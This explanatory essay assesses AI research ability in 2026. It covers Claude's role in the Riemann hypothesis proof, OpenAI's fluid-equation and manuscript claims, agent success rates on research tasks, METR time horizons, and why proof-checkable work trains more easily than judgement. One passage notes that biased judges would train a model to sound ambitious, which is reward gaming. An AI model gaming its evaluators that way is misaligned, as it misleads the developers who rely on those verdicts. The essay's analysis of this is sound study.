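Terence Tao, whom many consider the best mathematician alive, suggested in October that people and AI together might prove the hypothesis by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Alpöge and Claude proved it a month later, after mathematicians had tried without success since 1859. Ngo's definition includes new scientific discoveries among the tasks for a one-month AGI, and this was one of the greatest in the history of mathematics.

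The standard, however, is about what a model can do, and there is no sensible way to divide the credit between Claude and Alpöge, because both were essential if neither would have succeeded alone. Researchers could learn more by giving the same version of Claude other famous problems, sometimes with an expert like Alpöge, sometimes with an average mathematician and sometimes with no help.

Alpöge chose the problem, which he had wanted to solve since he was a student, and decided where to start. He also recognised that the 250,000 pages weren't fit to publish. Claude's contribution was brilliant, but this project doesn't show whether Claude would have chosen a promising approach or known when to abandon a bad one.

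### Seven hundred and twenty-two manuscripts

In September OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a "forced" version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. In this version, an outside force acts on the fluid. The Clay Institute's official statement of the problem allows such a force if the aim is to show that solutions can break down. The proof came from an unreleased internal model, not from GPT-6 Astra.

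Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on the same day showing that certain fluid equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Buckmaster alleged that an OpenAI researcher had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. The researcher called the allegations "false and inflammatory". We can't tell from this dispute over credit how much OpenAI's agents did by themselves.

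Outsiders checked the Riemann proof within a day. The public evidence for Navier–Stokes is weaker, and in late November Eisenstadt and Metz still wrote that AI "may" have solved it (*Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*).

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* describes hundreds of solutions to previously unsolved problems and progress on others, including the Riemann hypothesis. Many manuscripts come with Lean proofs, which others can check as they checked Alpöge's. OpenAI acknowledges that the rest could contain errors.

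If most of the 722 results are correct, they are in one way better evidence than a single famous proof, because they can't all be due to one lucky idea or one exceptional collaborator. But reliability depends on how often the model fails. Its success rate was about 36% if it produced these manuscripts from 2,000 problems, but under 1% if it tried 100,000.

A proof that a model found in an hour may be very clever, but it is weak evidence that the model could keep a project going for a month.

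### Nearly half of the afternoon tasks

Most research consists of much smaller jobs, such as fixing a program or finding out why an experiment failed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete such jobs for the company's own researchers. Between March and October, the share completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

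The kind of work also makes a big difference. The table combines OpenAI's figures with those in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some rows are broad categories and others are single types of task.

| Kind of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
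| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

To launch a training run, an agent has to get many settings right, and a single mistake can stop the run or waste a lot of computing. Monitoring the run mostly means watching for numbers that look wrong. The models are considered strong at coding, but the code they handle worst is a company's own specialised software, so a good score on coding benchmarks doesn't guarantee good results there.

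Software estimated the success rates. In the September version of the method, OpenAI said, an agent classified past sessions as successes or failures, and the company estimated how long each task would have taken a person. The results excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI has since updated the method, so the September and November figures aren't directly comparable.

Leaving out uncertain cases can change the success rate a lot. If a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks had no clear outcome and the 46% applied only to the rest, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% (if all the uncertain tasks failed) to about 60% (if they all succeeded). The most open-ended tasks are probably the hardest to classify, so the published figures may describe the research tasks that are easier to judge.

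An agent can fail a task in these figures and still be useful. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to intervene at least once. A researcher who spends five minutes correcting an agent may still save most of a day. But TechRadar also reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

### Sixteen minutes or nine hours?

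The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks data like these undermine the best-known charts of AI progress. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he compares the 80% horizons in company data with projections from METR's benchmark results. The horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the projections are roughly nine hours and six hours, which is 33 and 41 times too high. Naam says the gap is growing, and he explains it by saying that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them.

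OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. The next table is based on curves of the type METR uses, drawn through the two success rates for each month. For this, tasks in the shorter group count as 2.8 hours long and tasks in the longer group as 5.7 hours, the geometric mean of each range's endpoints.

| Month in 2026 | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
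| October | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are much shorter than any of the tasks they are based on, so they could easily be wrong. Naam also raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, so the close match with his 16 minutes is partly luck. Still, he seems to be right about reliability, since the 80% horizon in the table hardly changed. The 50% horizon, however, doubled about every five months, which is fast but slower than METR's recent trend.

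METR's defenders can point out that it bases its time horizons on how long newcomers take, while someone who knows a project may be ten times as fast. Naam replies that even a tenfold difference is too small to close the gap, and on his figures a factor of three or four would remain.

A better reply is that researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks than before. If the four-hour tasks of October were harder than those of March, the success rates understate how much the models improved. METR avoids this problem by using a fixed set of tasks.

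Newsroom America says people disagree about how to interpret the gap between real tasks and METR's original ones. METR estimates what an agent can do when the request is clear, while OpenAI estimates how often a busy researcher gets what she wanted. OpenAI's estimates are closer to the standard, which is about real work, but they have no human baseline. A colleague who received the same hurried message might also have done the wrong thing.

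### Engineering without acceptable results

In July, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from human studies that hadn't been published yet, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* found that the agents could do all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected their results on both questions.

This is closer to a complete project than anything in OpenAI's data, and it suggests that getting experiments to run is no longer the main difficulty. But the study is very small, the original authors may have been biased towards their own answers, and the agents used Claude Opus 4.8, which is older than today's best models.

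METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that test judgement more directly. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, but that Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models now reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

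Those statements are compatible only if the standard is lower than usefulness. For example, a design might be competent enough to discuss even if nobody would want to spend a month building it. On that reading, the models still fail the task in practice but have improved a lot within a year.

The result would be easier to interpret if METR's staff had also scored designs by people, without knowing who wrote which. Researchers also reject most of their own and each other's ideas. But an experienced evaluation designer would presumably have at least a few useful ideas in a large batch, and by this account the models had none.

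In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task probably used a collection of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5. The human comparison is useful, but these tasks are hard to mark fairly. If the marks depend on agreement with human raters, a model loses marks whenever it is right and the raters are wrong.

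Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on this kind of work will remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and said he wasn't surprised that models do less well on open-ended tasks.

### Why proofs are easier to train than judgement

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found the same pattern at AI companies. Agents complete projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, as in rewriting a program, making it faster or finding security holes. They are much weaker at strategic judgement.

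The way developers train models probably explains some of this. Reinforcement learning requires each of a model's attempts to be evaluated, and proofs are ideal for this because a program such as Lean can check them without human judgment. If each check took a minute, a thousand computers could check about 1.4 million proofs a day, while a research team that needs six months to find out whether a question was worth asking can evaluate only two questions a year.

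A verdict on a whole project also gives little information about what to change, because a failed project may have involved hundreds of decisions and the verdict doesn't show which of them was wrong. By contrast, Lean can find the exact line where a proof fails, so the model can repair that line and keep the rest.

Developers could instead ask people or other models to judge research ideas after a quick look. Random mistakes by these judges would be manageable, because developers could make up for them by collecting more verdicts. Suppose a judge accepts 82% of the good ideas and 18% of the bad ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates is then 64 percentage points, compared with 100 for a perfect judge, so a developer would need about 1/0.64², or 2.4, times as many verdicts to detect the same improvement.

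Consistent mistakes are much worse, because collecting more verdicts doesn't remove them. If the judges prefer ideas that sound ambitious, training will teach the model to sound ambitious, however many judges the developer hires. A model can't fool a proof checker this way if the checker accepts only valid proofs.

Models trained on proofs can do more than routine work. Claude's part in the Riemann proof required a new idea, and a checker can reward a new idea as well as an old one if it works. Training on such tasks may also improve models' judgement, which would fit the improvement in METR's design task. But a checker can only mark answers to questions that someone has already asked, and its marks don't show whether those questions were interesting.

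### People and models together

For now, the best research results seem to come from people and models working together. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup. According to METR, quoted in thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's staff said the benefit came mainly from AI assistance and less from fully autonomous contributions.

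A simple formula shows why a doubling doesn't require autonomous researchers. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*]

If agents did half the work instantly, the project would go twice as fast, because people would still do the other half at their old speed. The formula is only a rough guide, since a lab's progress also depends on its spending. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

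Outsiders can't settle the question from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.
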